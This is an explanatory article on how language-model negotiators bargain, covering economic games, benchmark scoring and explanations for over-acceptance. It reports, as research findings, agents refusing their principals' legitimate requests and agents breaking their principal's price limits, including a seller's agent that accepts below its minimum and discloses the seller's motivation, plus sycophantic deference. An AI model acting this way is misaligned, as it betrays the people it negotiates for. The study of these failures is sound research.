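# Default generosity and over-acceptance in language-model negotiators

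## Bargaining games, assistant training and how a negotiator is scored

Researchers have tested how large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, bargain over a split of some money, a used car or a supply contract. The models often offer the other side a good share, and they reach a deal in nearly every negotiation. Economists call the person who delegates a negotiation the principal. The principal would want to know whether the model bargained well or just gave way. The outcome alone often doesn't settle this, because skilled negotiators also close most of their deals.

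An early hint came from *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models and UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, on short stories structured like simple economic games. The larger GPT-3 models with instruction training tended to choose options that appeared cooperative, while size made little difference in the other models. The same choice can come from kindness or from calculation, and economists have long used two small games to tell these motives apart.

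### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who cannot refuse or respond. A dictator who cares only about money keeps everything, so any gift must have another motive. This inference holds only if the dictator understands that the two will not meet again, since otherwise a gift might earn a favour later. Chan and colleagues therefore required their scenarios to include a reason why the two parties would deal with each other only once, or why they would meet again.

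The size of a gift depends partly on the options available, so it does not measure generosity alone. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) let some dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Far fewer of them gave anything, though not all of them chose the most selfish option. Chan and colleagues offered their models just three splits (generous, equal and stingy), and a model that habitually picks the middle item would look fair even if fairness played no part in its choice.

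In the ultimatum game, a proposer divides a sum *p*, offering *y* to the responder and keeping *x* = *p* − *y*. The responder can accept this split or refuse it, in which case both get nothing. If the proposer offers 30 out of 100 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets 70 and the responder gets 30. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment with the game in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*.

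Game theory solves the ultimatum game backwards, starting with the responder. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount because refusing leaves them with nothing, and a proposer who expects this offers the smallest amount possible. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that this is not the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). Any split can be an equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. Backward reasoning rules out most of these equilibria because refusing would cost the responder money. Real people do refuse low offers, however, and proposers usually offer 40 to 50% of the sum.

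Giving in the ultimatum game can be strategic because the responder may reject a low offer. Suppose the proposer is dividing 100, and a responder would accept an offer of 40 with probability 0.95 and an offer of 10 with probability 0.2 (invented numbers). Offering 40 earns the proposer 0.95 × 60 = 57 on average, while offering 10 earns 0.2 × 90 = 18. A greedy proposer and a fair-minded one would therefore both offer 40, and nobody could tell from that offer which was which.

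Running both the ultimatum game and the dictator game helps show whether a proposer is responding to the risk of rejection. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, found that outcomes differed significantly between the two games when players earned real money, so fairness alone could not explain the offers. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003) found that even young children are strategic, offering much less as dictators than as ultimatum proposers. Similarly, a language model that gives half in both games isn't reacting to the responder's veto, but one that gives half with the veto and a tenth without it probably is. However, Forsythe and colleagues could not replicate the ultimatum outcome when players went unpaid. Language models are never paid, so comparing their ultimatum offers with those of paid people is less exact than it looks.

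The usual measure for responders is the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest amount a responder says it would take. Asking for this minimum shows how a responder would treat low offers even when nobody makes one. Güth and Kocher note that the method assumes anyone who accepts 30 out of 100 would also accept 40, which is true of most people but not of the few who refuse more than half. A low minimum is also ambiguous, because a responder who wants only money should accept 1 out of 100 in a single anonymous round. A model that accepts 1 may be deferential or may just have done the textbook calculation.

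It also helps to check which rules an experiment used. In the ultimatum game of Chan and colleagues, a responder who refuses loses its share, but the proposer keeps its own. Economists call this the impunity version. Refusing can't punish the proposer, so a model might sensibly accept a stingy split that it would refuse under the standard rules.

### Haggling with private limits

Most commercial bargaining differs from both games. The two sides trade offers on a price over several rounds, and neither knows the other's limit. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*.

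If a seller will not accept less than 60 and a buyer will not pay more than 100, those limits are their reservation values, the worst prices at which each does no worse than with no deal. The range from 60 to 100 is the bargaining zone. A sale at any price in this range creates a surplus of 100 − 60 = 40, and how the two sides divide it depends on the price. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 30 and the seller gains 10, so the buyer's surplus share is 30/40, or 75%, and the seller's is 25%. A price of 80 would split the surplus evenly.

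A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks end without a deal, and it can change the party's reservation value. If another customer has offered the seller 70, the seller has no reason to accept less, whatever the item cost. The zone shrinks to 70–100, and a price of 70, which used to give the seller a quarter of the surplus, now gives it none. Many experiments simplify this. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the outside option to zero for both sides, so an agent that leaves scores zero.

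If the seller's floor is again 60 but the buyer's ceiling drops to 50, the zone is empty, and this is a no-deal case. At 55 both sides lose 5, and at 65 the seller gains 5 while the buyer loses 15. No price suits both, so the right outcome is to leave. An agent isn't told which kind of case it is in, so it has to work that out from the other side's offers, and it may never be sure.

Hidden limits let an experimenter learn more from haggling than from the ultimatum game about whether a model respects its own limit under pressure, how much of the zone it captures, and whether it can walk away. But they also make a poor result harder to interpret, since it can reflect bad information as well as softness. The model can't see how large the surplus is, so a buyer with a ceiling of 100 who agrees to 90 may have reached the seller's lowest price or may have paid 30 more than necessary.

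The rules for reaching a price also vary. Bergemann and colleagues have the seller post a listing price, then the two sides take turns for up to ten rounds. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint of the two. A buyer who bids 80 against an ask of 70 pays 75, although a bid of 70 would have been enough for a deal.

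It can also be hard to tell what a model has agreed to. In free conversation, "I could maybe see 75" might be an offer, a guess or small talk. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by having the models make, accept and refuse offers through separate commands, alongside ordinary messages. One command lets a model end the negotiation without a deal.

### Turning outcomes into a score

The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It is easy to count and easy to misread, because it leaves out the price. Where a bargaining zone exists, the two parts fit together like this:

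average surplus share = agreement rate × surplus share when there is a deal

A failed negotiation counts as zero, so an agent's average share of the surplus over all negotiations is its average over the successful ones multiplied by the fraction that succeeded. An agent that closes every deal at 30% of the surplus averages 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30. One that reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations, at 60% of the surplus, averages 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. The second agent would need only 37.5% of the surplus in each successful deal to match the first.

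Zhang and colleagues use this same decomposition, and their results contain real cases of it:

| Agent | Agreement rate | Surplus share when there is a deal | Average surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: closes everything | 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Invented: holds out | 80% | 0.600 | 0.480 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |

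Doubao almost always reached agreement but earned much less than GLM-5.1. GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, failed to close nearly half of its feasible negotiations and also got worse terms in the ones it closed, so losing deals does not prove that a model is a tough negotiator.

GPT-4o-mini does better in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which had models bargain in a simulated supply chain. In the setting with the larger margin, it failed to reach a deal 15.4% of the time and struck irrational deals 11.8% of the time. Its expected profit as a buyer was still $2,782, against $2,059 for the much newer GPT-5.2. A model's score applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

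Results also depend largely on the opponent. When two agreeable models meet, the agreement rate will be high whichever of them conceded. Bergemann and colleagues address this by playing every model against every other in both roles. Zhang and colleagues instead use a simulated counterpart whose prices and acceptances follow a fixed rule, so that differences in results come from the model under test. The role matters too. Bergemann and colleagues found that sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing in their tournament, and they attribute this to the seller moving first. A buyer that gets 40% of the surplus in that game therefore isn't obviously too generous.

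Cases with no bargaining zone need a separate count, because every deal in them is a mistake by at least one negotiator and a higher agreement rate is therefore worse. Each pairing in that tournament faced 400 cases with a bargaining zone and 200 without. A perfect pair would agree in 400 of the 600 cases, or 66.7%, while a pair that always said yes would reach 100%, so pooling the two kinds of case would give the worse pair the higher agreement rate.

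Surplus figures can also omit losing deals. Bergemann and colleagues compute surplus shares only from deals that respect both sides' limits. If the buyer with a ceiling of 100 agrees to pay 110, that deal is left out of the average and counted only in the violation rate, the share of negotiations in which an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit. The surplus share alone therefore overstates how well an over-accepting model negotiates.

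### How a model becomes an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family, the main part of this stage covered 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The result is a base model, which produces likely continuations of a text but isn't specifically trained to help. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on pairs of prompts and good responses. These teach it to follow instructions and answer in a suitable format, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Preference training usually follows. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the model more likely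 to give the preferred kind. The model can learn directly from the pairs (direct preference optimization) or from a reward supplied by a second model that predicts people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a fixed rule determines the reward instead of people's preferences.

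An assistant-tuned model has been trained, after pretraining, to follow instructions and please its raters. If this training causes generosity in bargaining, a base model should bargain differently from the assistant built on it. Some developers release the model from each training stage, so the two can be compared. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, assembled seven such families, each with a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning and a version after preference or reward training. The versions in this last group were not all trained to please raters, since they include a mathematics model.

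Bergemann and colleagues place the cause earlier, in pretraining objectives that reward "fluency and agreeableness". It is easy to see why predicting text would reward fluency, but less clear why it would reward agreeableness, since the text includes quarrels and hard bargains. Preference ratings seem a more likely source, though confirming this would require evidence from each training stage separately.

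### The three claims

The charge against assistant-tuned negotiators is really three claims, and a model could be guilty of one without the others.

A model makes **generous offers** when it gives the other side more than good strategy requires. The dictator game is the cleanest test of this because it doesn't reward giving. Ultimatum offers and opening prices are weaker evidence on their own.

**Over-acceptance** occurs when a model accepts terms that a competent agent for the same principal would refuse or improve. The term covers both prices beyond the model's own limit and prices within it that a little more haggling would have improved. Violation rates count only prices beyond the limit.

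Some models are reluctant to leave a negotiation and keep going even when no acceptable terms exist. Bergemann and colleagues, drawing on earlier benchmarks, list this among the failures of general-purpose models. It is easy to miss because a model can avoid every bad deal by repeating its last offer until the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues therefore also count how often an agent recognises that no deal is possible and ends the talks itself.

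Their results already show that a model can have one habit of this sort without another. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes broke its own price limit when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly when a deal was possible but kept to its limit when none was.

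## Three explanations for why assistant models agree so often

Researchers disagree about why language models close nearly every deal they negotiate. Some think assistants learn to defer because developers train them on people's approval and people like others to agree with them, and that this habit carries over into bargaining. Others think the models are negotiating competently, since most test negotiations contain a deal that suits both sides and a good negotiator should find it. Assistants may also share no general disposition, and how a model bargains may depend on the model, its task and instructions, and what both sides have already written.

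### Deference

The deference explanation draws on research on sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. If people prefer answers that agree with them, preference training rewards agreement. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, and that human preference data measurably tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones.

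Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call most of the earlier evidence observational and work out how the bias would spread. In their idealised model, training reweights each answer that the base model might give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%, and that endorsing earns one more point of reward. At β = 1, the endorsing answers get a weight of 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 and the correcting ones 0.70, so the endorsing share rises to 54%. At β = 2 it reaches 76%. If the extra point went to the correcting answers instead, the endorsing share would fall to 14% at β = 1. Preference training therefore makes a model more sycophantic only when agreement earns the higher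 reward. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in the models and datasets they examined, and that the gaps predicted which way behaviour moved.

The habit may begin before preference training, though. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families. When a hint such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, even the base models moved towards B, and they moved further when the hint came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user instead objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they were less confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those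 they were most confident in.

Of the sycophancy results, this one bears most directly on bargaining, because objecting without a reason is close to what a buyer does by calling a price too high. It also complicates the explanation based on approval. The models already gave in after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and in one family (Tülu 3) preference training made them give in less. The study can't establish which part of the training caused the habit. It also tested mostly small models that answered with a single letter, which is very different from ten rounds of haggling.

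Sycophancy might carry over to negotiation because a negotiating assistant works for a principal but answers messages from the other side. The sample code in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) even puts the other agent's messages in the slot that normally holds the user's. A model that has learned to satisfy whoever is writing to it might try to satisfy the other side instead of its principal.

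Albayaydh and Zhao propose this link, arguing that a model trained to be agreeable has "a structural incentive to concede prematurely" or to accept the other side's framing. They acknowledge in their limitations that their experiment doesn't test this idea. In the experiment, pairs of agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, while the other had the reverse values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, whereas splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the maximum.

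Two Llama models negotiated freely, 30 times each. One reached a deal in about 97% of its negotiations, after a correction for agreements the software missed, and the other in 93.3%. Their deals captured about 75% and 76% of the maximum value, close to what an even split would give. This is weak evidence of deference, because an even split leaves each agent with 150 instead of 200, so neither gains from the other's deference. The agents may have missed the better trade. Both models were already assistants, so the experiment can't show what assistant training changed.

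Li and Shi (2026) go further in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* and say the root cause of agents' disloyalty to their principals is a trained tendency to defer to the current speaker. In one of their examples, a car seller's agent accepts a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, although the seller's minimum was $12,000, and then mentions that the seller seems motivated to sell. Their test of 13 models doesn't isolate the cause either, and its results don't fit well with a universal tendency to defer to the current speaker. Nine models failed their principals in at most 19.5% of cases, and the three that failed in more than half did so mainly because they refused the principal's own legitimate requests.

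### Competence

A competent agent should rarely walk away from a good deal, because doing so earns nothing. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 1,200 of each model's 1,800 negotiations contain a bargaining zone, and an agent would be right to reach a deal in all of them.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides the best quantitative evidence for this view. Its nine models reached agreement in 98.9% of 9,840 supply-contract negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest surplus the two sides could have made together, before counting the cost of delay. The least capable tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the most capable tier in none. The most capable models are assistants too, so if assistant training made models accept any proposal, they should also have accepted some money-losing contracts.

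The models also didn't agree quickly. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 predicted in equilibrium for perfectly rational parties, and the strongest tier took longer than the weakest. But the prompts gave the models the profit formulas and probabilities, which made a losing contract much easier to spot than in an ordinary negotiation. Total surplus also doesn't measure how the gains were divided, so a pair can get a perfect joint score even if the seller gives the buyer every dollar of gain.

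Conceding can be good bargaining. In the two-goods game, an agent that values A at 2 and B at 1 does best by giving up all of B in return for all of A, which earns it 200, compared with 150 from an even split. Anyone reading only its messages about B would think it had surrendered. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models that learned to concede selectively like this when their training rewarded good outcomes. They became more willing to refuse poor proposals and gave ground on the issues where doing so reduced their payoff least. In one of the games, training them only to imitate examples instead raised excessive concessions to 29.4%.

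A high agreement rate can also come from hard bargaining. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the most successful model opened far from its limit and conceded in measured steps. It had both the highest surplus share and the highest agreement rate, while a buyer that conceded quickly did worst on both. This supports the competence explanation and counts against the idea that being accommodating closes deals.

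Self-interested negotiators can miss deals that would benefit both sides when they don't know each other's limits. For example, a seller who would accept 60 might hold out for 85 and lose a buyer who would pay up to 80. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), whose result Bergemann and colleagues cite, showed that no voluntary trading rule can prevent every such loss without an outside subsidy when both limits are private and uncertain enough. Two models that closed every feasible deal might therefore be bluffing less than self-interested parties would. But the theorem doesn't establish how many deals must fail, so an agreement rate of 99% isn't proof of softness.

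There is also direct evidence that models lack negotiating skill. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that models could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms.

### No shared disposition

Assistants differ widely in how often they refuse requests under the same instructions, which suggests they don't share a common tendency to give in. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one model $100 and told it to keep as much as possible, though it could donate if that seemed reasonable. A second model then asked it for money. Fifteen models played 1,049 of these games, and their refusal rates for the opening request ranged from 27% to 100%.

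The identity of the model holding the money explained 47% of the variance in how much changed hands, while the identity of the model asking for it explained 2%. The gap narrowed to 22% versus 4% without the three holders that almost never gave anything away and the two that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves.

The same researchers used training to shift this behaviour a long way in both directions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant tried to persuade someone and almost never had to refuse anything. The share of its money that it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. They also trained a smaller model to imitate two models that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. In both cases, the content of the training examples was enough to change the behaviour, without people rating answers for agreeableness.

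Results also differ between developers in supply-contract negotiations. When models bargained against copies of themselves in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers received on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. All three companies train assistants, so assistant training alone doesn't determine which side concedes more. Instructions mattered even more than the developer. The level of patience the prompt assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced in the split.

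A model's own earlier replies can also affect how often it agrees. When Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is X" before a question, with X a wrong answer, the tuned models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. A model replies many times in a long negotiation, so a result from a single offer may not carry over.

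Individual models may well have bargaining dispositions, even if assistants as a group don't share one. Zhang and colleagues found that each model kept much the same style against six kinds of simulated opponent, but that styles differed widely between models. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) also found wide differences. On its measure of how rigidly a negotiator holds its position, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly above the human range of 0.64 to 0.72, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer.

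The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any result. It is testable only if it makes specific predictions, such as large differences between models and effects that change direction from one model or task to another. It also has to explain why agreement rates are so uniform. Of the 13 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 12 closed at least 95% of their feasible deals, most likely because these deals are easy to close.

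### Why the agreement rate cannot decide

Two hypothetical selling agents each have a floor of 60 and face buyers who open at 65 and would pay up to 100. The compliant agent accepts anything above its floor, so it sells at 65 and keeps 5 of the 40 available, or 12.5%. The skilled agent counters at 95, comes down slowly and sells at 85, keeping 25 of the 40, or 62.5%. After 100 sales, both have an agreement rate of 100%, but the compliant agent has earned its principal 500 above the floor and the skilled agent has earned 2,500.

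No-deal cases don't distinguish these two agents either. If the buyers will pay at most 50, they never offer the floor of 60, so both agents correctly refuse. Only an agent that ignores its floor would fail. A model can therefore pass every no-deal test and still give away nearly everything above its floor.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues included a simple program that moved 30% of the remaining distance towards its limit with each offer. The program closed 99.9% of feasible deals and kept 38.7% of the surplus, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and kept 69.4%. Neither made a deal when none was possible. The program had no training on human approval and no understanding of its opponent, so a negotiator can agree to nearly every feasible deal without being deferential or especially skilled.

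Surplus is more informative, but negotiators can earn similar surpluses in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents could earn as much as people while making more concessionary proposals.

### Where the predictions differ

The explanations can all be true, since a model might be good at finding deals and still concede too much when dividing the gains. They predict different results on other tests, although some of these predictions should be treated with care.

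In a dictator game, the recipient doesn't ask for anything, so a model that only gives way under pressure has no reason to be generous. Approval training would explain large gifts only if it had also taught the model that generosity looks good. If deference is the explanation, cooperative prompts should have only a small effect, because the model already concedes nearly everything (a ceiling effect). An instruction to bargain hard should then change its behavior much more.

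Tone is a useful test because an experimenter can change it without changing the other side's prices and limits. A skilled agent should then keep the same surplus whether the messages are warm or threatening. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that an agent trained on economic rewards held up against hostile opponents that often defeated general-purpose models, so at least some training seems to help.

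| Test | Deference | Competence | No shared disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot giving | Large gifts, and larger ones if the recipient asks | Small gifts when the model's task is to earn money; higher offers when the other side can refuse | Anything from nothing to half, depending on the model and the wording |
| Base against tuned models | Tuned models give more and concede sooner | Tuned models close more good deals and fewer bad ones, without keeping less of the surplus | The direction of the change differs between model families and training data |
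| No-deal cases | Models accept losing prices under pressure, or keep talking when they should leave | Models refuse and leave, and errors become rarer with capability | Some models break their limits and others don't, whatever their style in feasible deals |
| Cooperative prompts | Little change, because concessions are already near their maximum | Models concede more when told to, while agreement stays high | The size and direction of the effect depend on the model, role and task |
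| Surplus kept under friendly or hostile talk | Falls under both, even when the other side's prices don't change | Stays the same unless the talk reveals something about the other side's limit | Some models lose to warmth, some to threats and some to neither |

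## Whether models offer more than people do

A model that gives away half its money is unusually generous only if people in the same position would give less. Economists have run the dictator and ultimatum games with people for decades, so we have good averages for comparison.

### What people give, offer and refuse

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 dictator game experiments and found that people gave away 28.3% of the money on average. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) collected 94 standard dictator games, in which the average was 30.6%.

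Few people give the average amount, though. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution, 34.7% of players gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave everything. A model that gives half therefore matches about one person in four. It would be more unusual for a model to give half every time, or for models from several companies all to do so.

These averages depend on the rules. Capraro and colleagues also collected eight games in which the dictator could take money from the other player. The average gift in those games was −16.7%, so people took more than they gave. Engel reported no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-ran his analysis and found that it reduced giving, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications. Wording can also matter. In all-or-nothing games with identical payoffs,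 5% of people gave up the money when doing so was called "boost", and 29% gave it up when keeping it was called "steal". The models discussed below played the standard game, so the right comparison is the human average of about 28% to 31%.

People offer more when the other player can refuse. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the money on average, and responders refused 16.2% of offers. The average offer is about 12 percentage points above Engel's figure. The threat of refusal seems to account for the difference, though the comparison is rough because the two averages come from different experiments.

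Some groups make offers far from the average. Oosterbeek and colleagues cite an average offer of 26% among 21 people in Peru and 51% among 11 people in Japan. With groups this small, much of the gap may be chance, and their analysis found regional differences among responders but not among proposers. The amount of money had little effect, as the share offered fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest sum in their data and the largest.

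The 16.2% refusal rate is low because most proposers don't make low offers. Most responders turn down offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

### When an even split is nearly the selfish choice

Suppose a proposer is dividing 100 and wants only to earn as much as possible. The acceptance rates in this table are invented for illustration:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Expected earnings |
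|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 40 | 95% | 60 | 57 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |

A selfish proposer would offer 40, but splitting evenly instead costs only 7 on average, compared with the full 50 in the dictator game. A proposer who dislikes risk might pay that 7 to avoid a 5% chance of getting nothing. If the chance that a responder accepts 40 fell below 83%, offering 50 would earn more than offering 40 (because 0.83 × 60 is about 50) and would be the best of the three offers. A selfish proposer who was slightly pessimistic about responders would therefore split evenly and look fair.

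The selfish choice also depends on who is responding. Some of the models below would accept an offer of 1. A proposer who knew this could keep 99, so offering 50 would cost it 49 instead of 7. The risk of refusal can't justify an even split between two assistants unless the proposer has misjudged the other assistant.

### What models give when nobody can refuse

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested eight models from four companies, with 100 trials of each game. The dictator prompt told the model that it had 100 points, that its partner had none, and that it would earn whatever it kept. It didn't assign a persona or mention fairness. The ultimatum prompt asked for the model's minimum acceptable offer. The table gives average answers in points, with standard deviations in brackets, for three models that don't reason at length before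 answering:

| Player | Gift as dictator | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 (4.0) | 10.0 (11.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 (10.2) | 9.2 (3.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 (4.3) | 10.0 (11.5) |
| People | 28 to 31 | Most refuse 20 or less |

A fourth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave 41.0 points. GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of 100 trials, whereas about a quarter of people do. The reasoning counterpart of each of the four models gave less than the model itself, with amounts between 27.6 and 42.0 points.

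The prompt weakens this result by stating that everything else, including future interaction, was uncertain. A model might therefore have given points to earn a favour later. It seems unlikely that one phrase led the models to split the points evenly, but a prompt that ruled out future interaction would have excluded this explanation.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) didn't include that line and also found high giving. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, collecting 100 valid answers from each model in each role. GPT-4o always gave $50 out of $100. DeepSeek and Qwen also gave more than people did, but the paper did not report this for Llama.

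Wang and colleagues took their games and human data from a study that Mei and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2024, which tested ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the procedure. The system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", the first message suggests playing a game, and the second gives the rules. Wang and colleagues also put an example in the rules, in which the player keeps $60 and gives $40. This could pull answers towards $40, but GPT-4o gave $50, so the example can't fully explain its generosity.

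The even split also persists across different wordings of the question. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator instructions and gave each one ten times to eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B. Most models tended towards an even split. When they didn't split evenly, they usually gave more than half, and the Grok, Gemini and Llama models often gave away most of the money.

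Qwen2.5-7B was the exception and tended to keep more than the other models did. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the same model gave more than people did. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be selfish compared with other assistants and still give more than 28%.

Small changes in wording affected how much some models gave. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split throughout. A single dictator-game result is therefore more reliable for some models than for others, and one from Gemini deserves little trust.

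The system prompt also affected generosity. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models became markedly more generous when Einwiller and colleagues used the much longer system prompt from DeepSeek's product. Most experiments use a short system prompt or none, so they may understate how much an assistant gives in a real product.

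### Why the gifts may not mean much

Models never play for real money, whereas Oosterbeek and colleagues included only studies in which people played for real money. If a model has no use for money and no instruction to earn any, it has no reason to keep more than half, and an even split may be the neutral answer. Einwiller and colleagues list a lack of self-interest or goals among the possible explanations for their results.

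When Sadab and colleagues told models to keep as much money as possible, some refused every opening request for a donation. A model that gives away half of its own imaginary money may therefore still be careful with a principal's real money. A dictator game that gives the model no such goal can't show whether it will be.

People also approve most of an even split. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) elicited people's norms for dividing 10 units of money, and their ratings peaked at 5, whether a human or a language model made the split. If an assistant has learned to give answers that people rate well, an even split is a sensible guess at what the user wants to read. But people who approve of an even split in a game may not want their own agent to offer one to a car dealer.

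The models' training data may also include reports of these experiments, but copying the human average can't explain the gifts, because a model that did this would give about 28, not 50. A model could still overestimate how much people give. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from their 94 standard games and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. It predicted average giving of 42.4%, about 12 points too high, and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games. It predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything away, but only 8.5% did. GPT-4 might therefore give much more than most people do while matching its own estimate of normal behavior. However, this tested its predictions, not its own choices.

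### Offers when the other side can refuse

There is less evidence on ultimatum offers, since Li and Shirado's models played only the responder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, only Qwen offered more than people did. GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave more than people did in the dictator game, but Wang and colleagues found no such gap when the other player could refuse.

Much of this difference between the games comes from people changing their offers. They give about 28% when the recipient can't refuse and offer about 40% when the recipient can, which brings them closer to a model that offers half in both games. The models' excess generosity is therefore largest in the game without a veto and mostly disappears in the one that is closer to bargaining. Ultimatum offers are weak evidence that assistants give too much, since a normal human offer is already quite generous.

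Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one answer at random from the model and one from the human players. A model passed if, in more than half of the draws, its answer was at least as likely to come from a human as the player's answer was. GPT-4o passed in every game even though it gave exactly $50 every time, because $50 is a very common human answer. The test doesn't measure how much less the model's answers vary than those of a group of people. On a measure of spread across all five roles in the study, people scored 0.231 and GPT-4o 0.054.

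GPT-4o is more generous than the average person, about as generous as the many people who split evenly, and less generous than the few who give everything away, so it would be misleading to call it more generous than people in general. It is also much more predictable than any group of people, and in a negotiation, an opponent who knows what it will do can plan around it.

### Why a low minimum is hard to interpret

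As responders, most of the models would accept much less than people. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in all 100 trials, and every model except DeepSeek set a lower minimum than the human players. Li and Shirado's figures are also low, at around 10 points for the three models in the table. (Their own table labels these numbers an acceptance rate, but they are minimum offers. A score of 0.100 means that the model would accept 10 points, and not that it accepted a tenth of offers.)

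A minimum of 1 could come from deference or from the textbook calculation that 1 is better than nothing. It could also come from kindness, since refusing would cost the proposer 99.

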